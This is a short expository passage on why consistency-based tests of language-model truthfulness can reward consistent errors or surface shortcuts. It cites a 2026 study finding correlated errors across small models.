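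The method has a serious weakness as a test of truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time reveals just as much about the question as one that is always right. If half of the questions have an even number of words, a model that says "yes" only to those would earn a dollar on average, more than the 64 cents it could earn by working out the answers. The theorem does not rule this out because counting words, like checking an essay's spelling, produces a different signal from working out the answer.

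Consistent errors are common in practice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around an average that was often wrong, so asking again did not correct the error. Asking a different model often would not have helped either, because the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values.
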